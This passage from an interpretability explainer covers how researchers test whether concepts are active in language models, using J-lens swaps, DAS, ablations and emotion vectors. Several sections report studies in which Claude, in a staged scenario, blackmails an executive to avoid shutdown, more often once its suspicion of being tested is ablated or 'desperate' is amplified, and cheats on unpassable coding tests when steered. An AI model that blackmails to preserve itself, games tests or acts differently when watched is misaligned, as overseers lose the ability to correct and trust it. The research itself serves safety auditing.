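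So every swap had succeeded even though the concept had the wrong name. The same attempt to split the representation failed in the network that compared pairs, so that network does seem to represent the relation itself. An auditor who finds a part of the model that acts like "misleading the buyer" should also check whether it consists of simpler concepts, such as "buyer" and "defect".

### The J-lens swap

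DAS needs many examples with known answers. The J-lens already supplies a direction for each word in the vocabulary, based on how activations tend to affect what the model says. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses these directions to swap one concept for another without a source prompt. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

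c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two weights in c that make the weighted sum of the two vectors as close as possible to h. The function σ swaps these weights, so "ant" gets the weight "spider" had, and vice versa.

Suppose the two vectors lie along the first two axes and h = (5, 1, 2). Then c = (5, 1) and σ(c) = (1, 5). Adding their difference, (−4, 4), to the first two numbers of h gives h′ = (1, 5, 2). The third number stays the same, as does any component of h at right angles to both vectors.

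The pseudoinverse matters when the vectors overlap. Let "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let h = (1, 0, 2), which contains spider but not ant. The inner products of h with the two vectors are 1 and 0.6, as if ant were partly present. The pseudoinverse gives the right weights, 1 and 0, and swapping them gives (0.6, 0.8, 2), which contains ant but not spider. Swapping the inner products instead gives (0.84, 0.32, 2), which still contains more spider than ant.

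On the spider prompt, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers swapped it for "ant" at every token position, so attention couldn't restore the spider concept from an unedited word such as "webs". The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Swaps also worked on other kinds of unstated concepts. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and ended the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the couplet with "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme had influenced earlier words. When they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

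In a test of decision-making, the prompt listed a series of past choices between A and B and included whether the last one had made the model happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" when the outcome was happy and "switch" when it was sad. Swapping the representations of these words reversed the model's next choice in both cases.

The researchers ran a broader test on 50 two-hop prompts, picking each alternative at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. They counted a swap as a success only if the model's top answer became the correct one for the alternative. The success rate was 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Arbitrary damage would seldom produce the right answer for a randomly chosen alternative, so these successes are good evidence that the models often use the unstated concept.

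### One swap for many questions

If the model has a general representation of France, then a single swap to China should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The researchers tested this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question, for a total of 192 trials. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 trials (40 per cent). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

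Whether a swap succeeded depended largely on how strongly the original concept appeared beforehand. The researchers measured this as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the relevant positions. Countries had the highest similarities and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in directions that don't match the vectors for number words, in which case the swap missed the representation the model was using. Even when a concept appears clearly, only some tasks may depend on it.

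The strength of the swap also affects what we can conclude when it succeeds. The model that memorised the spider sentence from a quiz may well use the animal to look up the number of legs on other prompts. A strong enough "ant" signal could trigger that lookup on the spider prompt and produce a 6, even though the original 8 came from the memorised sentence.

An ordinary swap gives "ant" only the weight that "spider" already had. If that is enough to produce 6, the original spider representation was probably strong enough to support 8 in the same way. This argument doesn't work when the swap is made at double strength, so swaps that succeed only then are better evidence that the representations can affect the answer than that the model was using them on the original input. To check whether it was using "spider", we could remove "spider" without adding "ant" and see whether the score for 8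 falls.

### Controls on the J-lens results

J-lens vectors come from effects on the model's output, so the vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and the one for "ant" a little of "6". The swap could then change the answer directly, without any step that involves an animal.

To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But at the median, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network. A hidden answer is therefore unlikely to explain the results as a whole, though it could still contribute on individual prompts.

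The order was similar on an arithmetic prompt. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. Activation patching confirmed that these values affected the computation at the depths where the lens showed them.

Another possibility is that any direction correlated with the concept would work as well as a J-lens vector. To test this, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept through other clues and asked other questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts.

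| Swapped representation | Trials that gave the predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60 |
| J-space part of the probe | 61 |
| Remainder of the probe | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6 |

The J-space part had more than twice the success rate of the remainder, despite being much smaller, so the parts of the concept's representation are not equally effective. The last row helps explain the remainder's 28 per cent success rate. When the researchers held the J-space part at its original value throughout the run, most of the remainder's effect disappeared. The remainder therefore seems to work mainly by leading later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, rather than through a separate route to the answer.

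Most of what a probe detects can contribute little to the answer, even when the concept it detects is active.

### The subspace illusion

A swap can give the predicted answer by way of a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x from input to output:

h = (x, 0, x)

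y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network uses only h₃. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). The source is 4 higher along h₁ and the same along h₂. The swap spreads this difference equally over the two, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the predicted result, even though the swap did not change h₃. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap uses a direction that carries information but has no effect on the output to activate one that is normally dormant.

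They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each prompt named two people, such as Mary and John, and then described John giving something to someone, so the correct last word was "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that represented which name came first. They measured a swap's effect as the percentage of the correct name's lead in score that it removed. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal scores on average, and above that the wrong name scores higher.

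| Place in layer 8 | Learned direction (%) | Without its disconnected part (%) | Whole activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the feedforward block | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

Inside the feedforward block, at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the block's output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the direction's effect vanished. Replacing the block's whole activation didn't shift the model toward the wrong name at all. The residual stream has no fully disconnected dimensions, so the researchers instead removed the part of the direction that three important attention heads can't read. All three interventions had similar effects there. The researchers consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers have computed at a position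 has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good directions. The toy network really uses the direction h₃, but part of h₃ lies in the space of changes that don't affect the output, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 cancel out. Removing that part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion by this test.

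Wu and colleagues also question the experiments by Makelov and colleagues. The direction in the feedforward block changed GPT-2's answer in only about 4 per cent of swaps, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training could have found a direction that only produces one answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. When they repeated the search on the names task, swaps in the residual stream succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

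Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They note that the roles of the toy network's directions depend on how we choose the axes, and they tested their directions for the names task on new names and sentences. They also argue that a component can matter without changing the model's top answer, because several components may each contribute part of the effect.

Wu and colleagues are right that the test isn't conclusive on its own, but the result for the whole block is harder to dismiss. If the feedforward block had been passing later layers information about which name came first, replacing its entire activation should have made the model more likely to choose the wrong name. The block could still contain two representations that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common. The two groups largely agree about the residual stream, where the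 J-lens swaps take place.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a related problem that doesn't require a dormant direction. A language model could be given an extra neuron that is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman, and that nothing else in the model reads. The model also has a direction that it uses to choose between "is" and "are". A swap along the direction halfway between the neuron's direction and this one would turn the difference in gender into a change in number. Replacing "man" with "woman" in this way could then make the model write "are", even though the subject is still singular.

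They found such "parasite features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that right answers under intervention are necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model. In the example, changing the gender neuron alone would expose the problem, because it would have no effect.

This is a more serious problem for DAS than for the J-lens swap. DAS searches for whatever direction makes the swaps succeed, so it can find a combination that the model never uses. The researchers computed the J-lens vectors from ordinary text, without reference to legs or spiders, so they could not fit the vectors to the test.

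### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation produces each possible output.

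If every prompt has its own activation, a powerful enough map can identify the prompt and compute the animal. After the swap, it can choose an activation that makes the network output the right number of legs. The map itself has then solved the riddle, as an unlimited probe could.

In their experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the names task with language models whose weights were still random, and over 80 per cent on the task of comparing pairs with random networks. Such a score can't be evidence that the network uses the algorithm, because these networks couldn't do the task.

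Linear maps usually avoid this problem, but not always. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, it failed in small ones, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A researcher should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, as she would with a probe.

If models represent some concepts nonlinearly, we would miss those concepts with linear maps, but we could find anything with unrestricted ones. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. It may not matter much in practice, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model used a nonlinear representation as a causal variable, although some of these models' linear features need more than one dimension. The lack of known cases may partly reflect that researchers have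 mostly looked for linear representations.

### Activations the model would never compute

A swap can also create an activation unlike any the model normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem. In the toy network that copies a number, every natural activation has zero as its middle value, but the swap produced (3, 2, 1). As with removals, the later layers' response to such an activation may be weak evidence of how the model works on ordinary inputs.

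J-lens swaps probably have this effect too. They change the activation along only two vectors, and most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space. After the swap, the J-space contains "ant", but much of "spider" may remain elsewhere in the activation, and the prompt still contains the word "webs". A normal sentence about ants would not produce this mixture.

Replacing one concept with another can produce an unnatural mixture of activations, which makes a failed swap harder to interpret than a successful one. A swap may fail because the mixture disrupts the computation, even if the model was using the concept. Disruption alone would seldom produce the predicted answer, so a success is less ambiguous. Interchange interventions lessen the problem because they copy values from a real run, but combining those values with the rest of another run can still produce an unnatural mixture.

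### Why moving a present concept may change nothing

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same kind of edit can have a large effect in one context and none in another. They choose a set of words that express a concept and measure their total probability. When we move an activation slightly along a direction v, that total changes by approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

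Here J is the table of derivatives for this particular prompt, so Jv lists how much each word's score changes. The list r has a 1 for every word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. σ is the standard deviation and Corr the correlation, both of which give more weight to more probable words. The three factors have names:

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how much the move changes the words' scores relative to one another.
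- Responsiveness, σ(r), is how much room the concept's probability has to change.
- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), is how far the move favours the concept's words over others.

Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2, and the concept is the answer 6. A direction that raises only the score of "6", by 1 for each unit we move, has a capacity of 0.4, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1. The probability of "6" therefore starts to rise at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 per unit. A direction that raises both scores equally has a capacity of zero, so it doesn't change the probabilities. A direction that raises only the score of "8" has an alignment of −1, so it makes "6" less likely.

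Responsiveness equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when p is one half, but only 0.01 when p is 1 in 10,000. When a model is almost certain of its answer, even an edit that changes the scores considerably will therefore change the probabilities very little. This is a good reason to measure the lead of "8" over "6" in scores, as our definition of an active concept does.

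Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They moved activations along each concept's direction in 16,000 passages and compared cases where each factor was high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect of the move by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. With low alignment, the move could make the concept's words less likely. When all three factors were low, the move had almost no effect.

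Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation. The later layers' sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1 per cent of the available dimensions. A probe can easily read a concept from the other 99 per cent. Restricting probes to the high-capacity directions lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent and made them 17 to 118 per cent better at steering the model's text towards the concept.

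Alignment also varied with position in the prompt. In one example, the prompt was "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the researchers tried to make the model output "green". The last word had more than three times the capacity of earlier positions, but an alignment of only 0.14. Alignment was 0.88 at the word "green", and moving the activation there had an effect 3.2 times as large, even though "green" came seven positions earlier.

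The best direction for promoting a concept differed greatly between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context kept at most 40 per cent of its alignment in another, and less than 10 per cent in early layers. These experiments added a direction to the activation instead of swapping two concepts, and measured how likely the model was to say words for the concept. Still, they suggest that some J-lens swaps fail because the J-lens averages over many contexts, so its vector for "spider" may poorly match the direction that matters on a particular prompt.

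If an auditor swaps out "misleading" and the recommendation stays the same, the concept may still be active. She could repeat the swap at other layers and positions, and with a direction taken from similar prompts. She could also try the same edit on a prompt where the answer is known to depend on the concept. If that answer doesn't change either, the unchanged recommendation in the supplier case is almost no evidence about whether the concept is active.

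## The same information in different tasks

A swap can also leave an answer unchanged because the model gets the same information from a different representation. For example, Claude needs information about a passage's language both to name the language and to keep writing in it, but it may use different parts of the activation for the two tasks. If so, a representation can be active for one task and inactive for the other, even when the text is the same.

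*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test of this on eight short prose passages, none of which names its own language. For each passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, continue the passage, or judge whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the answers were:

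| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

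Across the eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task. The swap changed the answer on almost every trial in which the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect on the other two tasks. Someone who looked only at the lens couldn't have predicted which answers would change.

But the researchers made this swap only at the question's tokens. The passage's tokens kept their original "Spanish" representation, which attention could have carried forward when the model continued the text. The unchanged continuation might therefore depend on this unedited copy in the J-space rather than on a representation outside it.

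### Counting characters

An experiment on counting characters avoids this problem because the researchers edited every token position. They used 11 passages whose lines break at a fixed width. To continue such a passage correctly, the model has to track the length of the current line.

When the model only had to continue one passage, it broke the line at roughly the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. When it had to give the first letter of the length, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer was "F". The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties. The stated length became 65 and the letter became "S", but the line break didn't move. The other passages showed the same pattern.

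The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because swapping two weights that are both close to zero changes almost nothing. Stronger evidence is that the model broke lines correctly while the lens showed no count. The lens did show counts when a question required them, so it wasn't simply unable to detect them.

Grammar and style gave similar results. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage in British spelling, it wrote "colour", but the lens showed the name of the dialect at few or no positions. When the same passage followed a question about the dialect, the lens showed the name at several positions. The researchers found the same pattern for tense, tone and grammatical number. In every case the model's next word fitted the property, whether or not the lens showed the property's name.

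### What a failed swap rules out

Our definition of an active concept assumes an edit that changes the concept's value in an activation. A J-lens swap changes only one representation of that value, and there may be others.

Suppose an activation encodes the language of a text twice, as a and b, each +1 for Spanish and −1 for French. "Spanish" leads "French" by 3a when the model names the language, and a Spanish next word leads a French one by 3b when it continues the text. Changing a from +1 to −1 moves the first lead from 3 to −3 and leaves the second at 3. A researcher who knew only about a would report that the model doesn't use information about the language when it continues the text. But the model is writing Spanish, so it must be using that information, and changing b would show this.

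If a swap works on other tasks but fails on this one, the failure can show that the model didn't rely on that representation for that output, but not that it ignored the information. A claim that the model uses some information should specify the representation, along with the place, the output and the alternative.

A model can represent the same information in different forms even when its only task is to answer questions about it. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models represent a person's name or traits in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another once the text has moved on. The models could use only the first format to answer explicit questions.

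Even within the J-space, the role of a concept can depend on the layer. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe a test with passages that imply a concept without naming it. One passage implies France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model was told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Ablating "France" in the later J-space layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Ablating it in the earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. In the early layers, "France" was active when the model had to avoid saying it and mostly inactive when the model had to say it.

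This gives the auditor in the supplier case a reason to keep investigating after a failed swap of "misleading". The researchers warn that a model could practise a bad behaviour so thoroughly in training that it no longer involves the J-space. If a model had learned to leave out defects this thoroughly, the lens might show nothing suspicious.

### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", which the model then output. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Soccer" with that of "Rugby", the model output "Rugby" instead.

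Some effect on the model's report is expected, because the researchers built J-lens vectors from their effects on what the model says. To test whether other representations of the same concept would work as well, they took the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. As in the two-hop tests, they split this vector into a J-space part, here made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then repeated the swaps across 14 categories with edits of equal size, and counted a swap as successful when the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

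When the task was to name a concept, swapping J-lens vectors succeeded in 88 per cent of trials, swapping the J-space part in 59 per cent and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when the researchers held the J-space at its original values. In the two-hop task, swapping the remainder produced the predicted answer in 28 per cent of trials, even though success was defined more strictly. Naming a concept therefore seems to depend on the J-space even more than reasoning with the concept does.

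Adding a J-lens vector doesn't simply force the model to output the vector's word, either. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. The model produced "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, not at the start.

The model can also bring a concept into the J-space on request. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Neither the fruit nor the arithmetic affected the copied sentence, so these concepts were present but inactive for that output.

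Telling the model to ignore a concept only partly works. The concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it. It appeared more often when the prompt said to ignore it, for example because it was irrelevant to the task, but much less often than when the prompt said to focus on it. Telling the model "don't think about" the concept was less effective, and the concept appeared about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. For categories and sums, a mere mention made the concept appear nearly as often as an instruction to focus on it did.

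An auditor whose prompt includes "do not mislead the buyer" should therefore expect to see "mislead" in the lens for that reason alone.

### Removing the contents of the J-space

The experiments so far changed one concept at a time. To see which abilities depend on the J-space in general, the researchers found the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token position and removed the activation's component along each, over a range of layers. They left alone the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation wouldn't just delete the answer. They tested Sonnet 4.5 with this ablation on 14 tasks.

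| Little affected, even by the heaviest ablation | Reduced to well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-hop questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Completing analogies |
| Classifying sentiment | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation, summaries and sonnets |

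Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but on ordinary text the ablated model usually predicted the same next word as before. When it didn't, the original prediction often depended on something the text implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model's continuation was still plausible in these cases, but more generic.

Anthropic's summary is that without the J-space, Claude keeps skills such as recalling simple facts but loses higher-order thinking. The trivia questions don't fit this summary neatly, since they mainly test recall. The columns also differ in how the model answers, because in the first it chooses among options or finds the answer in the text, while in the second it has to come up with the answer itself. The ablation might therefore damage the model's ability to produce new content as much as its ability to reason.

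Results on maths word problems are evidence against that as a full explanation. The ablated model did much better on them when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, even though writing out the working produces more text. The researchers suggest that the written steps replaced the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held. If so, a concept that is active in the J-space when the model answers directly can be much less important there when the model shows its work.

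The ablation also made the model's descriptions of experience more mechanical, though they remained fluent. This happened both when the model described its own stream of consciousness and when it described what another person was feeling, so the effect concerns language about experience in general and isn't specific to the model's own state.

Ablating a chosen set of words gives a more specific test. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. When they ablated words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", that share fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The suspicion of being tested was therefore active in some of the refusals. The model still refrained in the other 167 runs, often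 on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

### The workspace claim and its critics

The researchers interpret these results through global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The theory describes the brain as many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where it is available to all of them.

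*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude. The model can report the J-space's contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them in many tasks, while routine processing goes on without them. The model's weights are consistent with this. In the relevant layers, the feedforward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Disabling the 1 per cent of attention heads best suited to copying J-lens vectors between positions cut the rate at which the model reported a planted thought from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of random heads didn't reduce it.

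The researchers don't claim that Claude has everything the theory attributes to the brain. They haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised systems, and no layer feeds back to an earlier one within a single pass through the model.

They also can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They call tasks that don't need it "automatic", and suggest that this could define the word. But then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. We can test the claim only if we identify automatic tasks in some other way, for example by how often they occur in the training data.

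Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also list differences from the human workspace:

- Ignition: in the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and the first draft of the Claude study hadn't shown this.
- Capacity: about 25 concepts at once is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory.
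- Recurrence: loops between brain regions keep a thought going, while a language model passes information forward through its layers once per token.
- Self: Claude has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights.

The researchers addressed the point about ignition with the ambiguous-evidence test mentioned earlier. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries' input vectors, and varied the weights. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This sharp switch appeared in both the J-space and the activation as a whole, and the J-space was only somewhat quicker to develop it. The result shows that the model settles on one reading, but gives only limited support to the idea that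 entry to the J-space causes it to settle.

The objection about capacity is weaker now because the 25 vectors usually amount to far fewer separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache accept this but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. On recurrence, they concede that successive layers could partly substitute for a loop, and that the model also reads back the words it has written.

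Anthropic invited their commentary, and they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the study's researchers while the work was still changing, so it isn't a fully independent review. Their most useful contribution may be the experiments they prompted. In one experiment, whose results are preliminary, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Ablating the J-space impaired the model's completion when many distractor words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

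The invited commentaries include one by Dehaene and colleagues, one by four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious, and one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those findings aren't unique to Claude.

Dehaene and Naccache believe that entering a global workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. Many philosophers disagree, and the Claude study takes no position on whether the model has experiences. We can decide which concepts are active without settling this, because the swaps and ablations show which concepts the model used on particular tasks, whether or not "workspace" is the right name for the J-space.

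### Whose concept it is

If the lens shows "desperate", we still don't know who is desperate. It could be the user, a character in a story, or the assistant the model is playing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that training pushes models to act like a human-like character, so we should take the last possibility seriously.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

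The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol, is delighted that the pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" reading in later layers. That reading fits the danger of the situation, or the reply that the model is about to write, but not how the user claims to feel.

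Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the "operative" emotion at each token, meaning the one relevant to processing the current text and predicting what comes next. They used eight prompts where the user's emotion differed from the emotion the researchers expected in the reply. Readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with the average readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

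To test whether the model uses separate vectors for different people, the researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different emotions. The vector for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn was very similar to the vector for the human's emotion during the human's turn. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also resembled each other, but were nearly orthogonal to those for the current speaker's emotion. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same vectors. The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker from the other speaker, and the researchers found no emotion vector specific to the assistant.

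They also looked for a lasting emotional state that a probe could read even when the emotion was irrelevant to the current words. A probe trained on dialogues with hidden or unexpressed emotions identified the right one of 15 emotions in 39 to 83 per cent of test cases, depending on the type of dialogue. Guessing would be right in about 7 per cent. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. Instead of maintaining a lasting state, the model may look up a character's emotion when it is relevant. For example, when a sentence referred back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" reading was low in early layers and rose in later ones.

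These vectors can affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 on another blackmail scenario while adding or subtracting a vector 5 per cent as long as a typical activation.

| Edit | Runs with blackmail (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Add "desperate" | 72 |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0 |
| Add "calm" | 0 |
| Subtract "calm" | 66 |

Adding "desperate" shows only that the model's choice can respond to the concept, much as forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. The drop from 22 per cent to zero is better evidence that the concept influenced the unedited runs. It isn't conclusive, because subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation past neutral and towards the opposite emotion. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad.

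A concept can affect a model's behavior without showing in its text. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, adding more of the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent over the range the researchers tried. In one such run, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. These results don't imply that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress.

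The blackmail transcripts also show why it matters whom a concept describes. The reading on the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read an executive's plea to keep his affair secret, and it was high again when the model, as the assistant, considered how to avoid restrictions on itself. The vector described the executive in the first case and the assistant in the second.

Later training affects whether the concepts that appear are the user's or the assistant's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which had learned only to predict text. As the two models read the user's statement that the pain was gone after 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" in Sonnet 4.5, but "pain" and "feels" in the base model. In nine prompts where the user mentioned a bereavement in passing, words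 of sympathy also tended to rank higher in Sonnet 4.5 than in the base model before the reply began.

Some of the finished model's concepts seem to be about its own conduct. When it played one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn. They didn't appear when it answered as Claude, or in the base model. In another test, the researchers made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model still argued for the option in 88 per cent of cases. The objection may have been present without affecting the argument, though the researchers didn't test this by removing it.

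In the supplier case, the concept "misleading" could describe the supplier's sales letter, the model's own recommendation, or both. The auditor could replace the letter with an honest one and leave the defect in the records. If "misleading" was still active when the model began its recommendation, the letter could not be the reason. She could then remove the concept at that point to see whether the model mentioned the defect.

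## Descriptions of a model's state in ordinary language

If the J-lens shows "misleading" and "buyer" in the supplier case, the auditor still has to guess how the two words are related. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences, such as "the recommendation hides a defect from the buyer". But a model that can write such a sentence can also guess well, and the auditor may not be able to tell whether the description is a guess or a reading of the activation.

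### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit the information given to the describing model. In their system, built at the research organisation Transluce, an encoder turns activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions from that list. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

At each token, the encoder takes the activation h from layer 15, which has 4,096 numbers, and computes

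h′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc h + b)

W_enc has one row for each of 32,768 concepts, so W_enc h + b gives every concept a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores, and W_emb turns the result into a vector, h′, that the decoder can take as input. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trained weights. It receives h′ and a question, but not the original activation or the text. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that would help answer many different questions.

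The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. They cut passages into three stretches of 16 tokens each. Llama read the first two, the encoder compressed the activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. This training needs no labels, but a concept can help the decoder predict the text even if Llama's own later layers ignore it. A concept's place among the top 16 therefore doesn't show that Llama used it.

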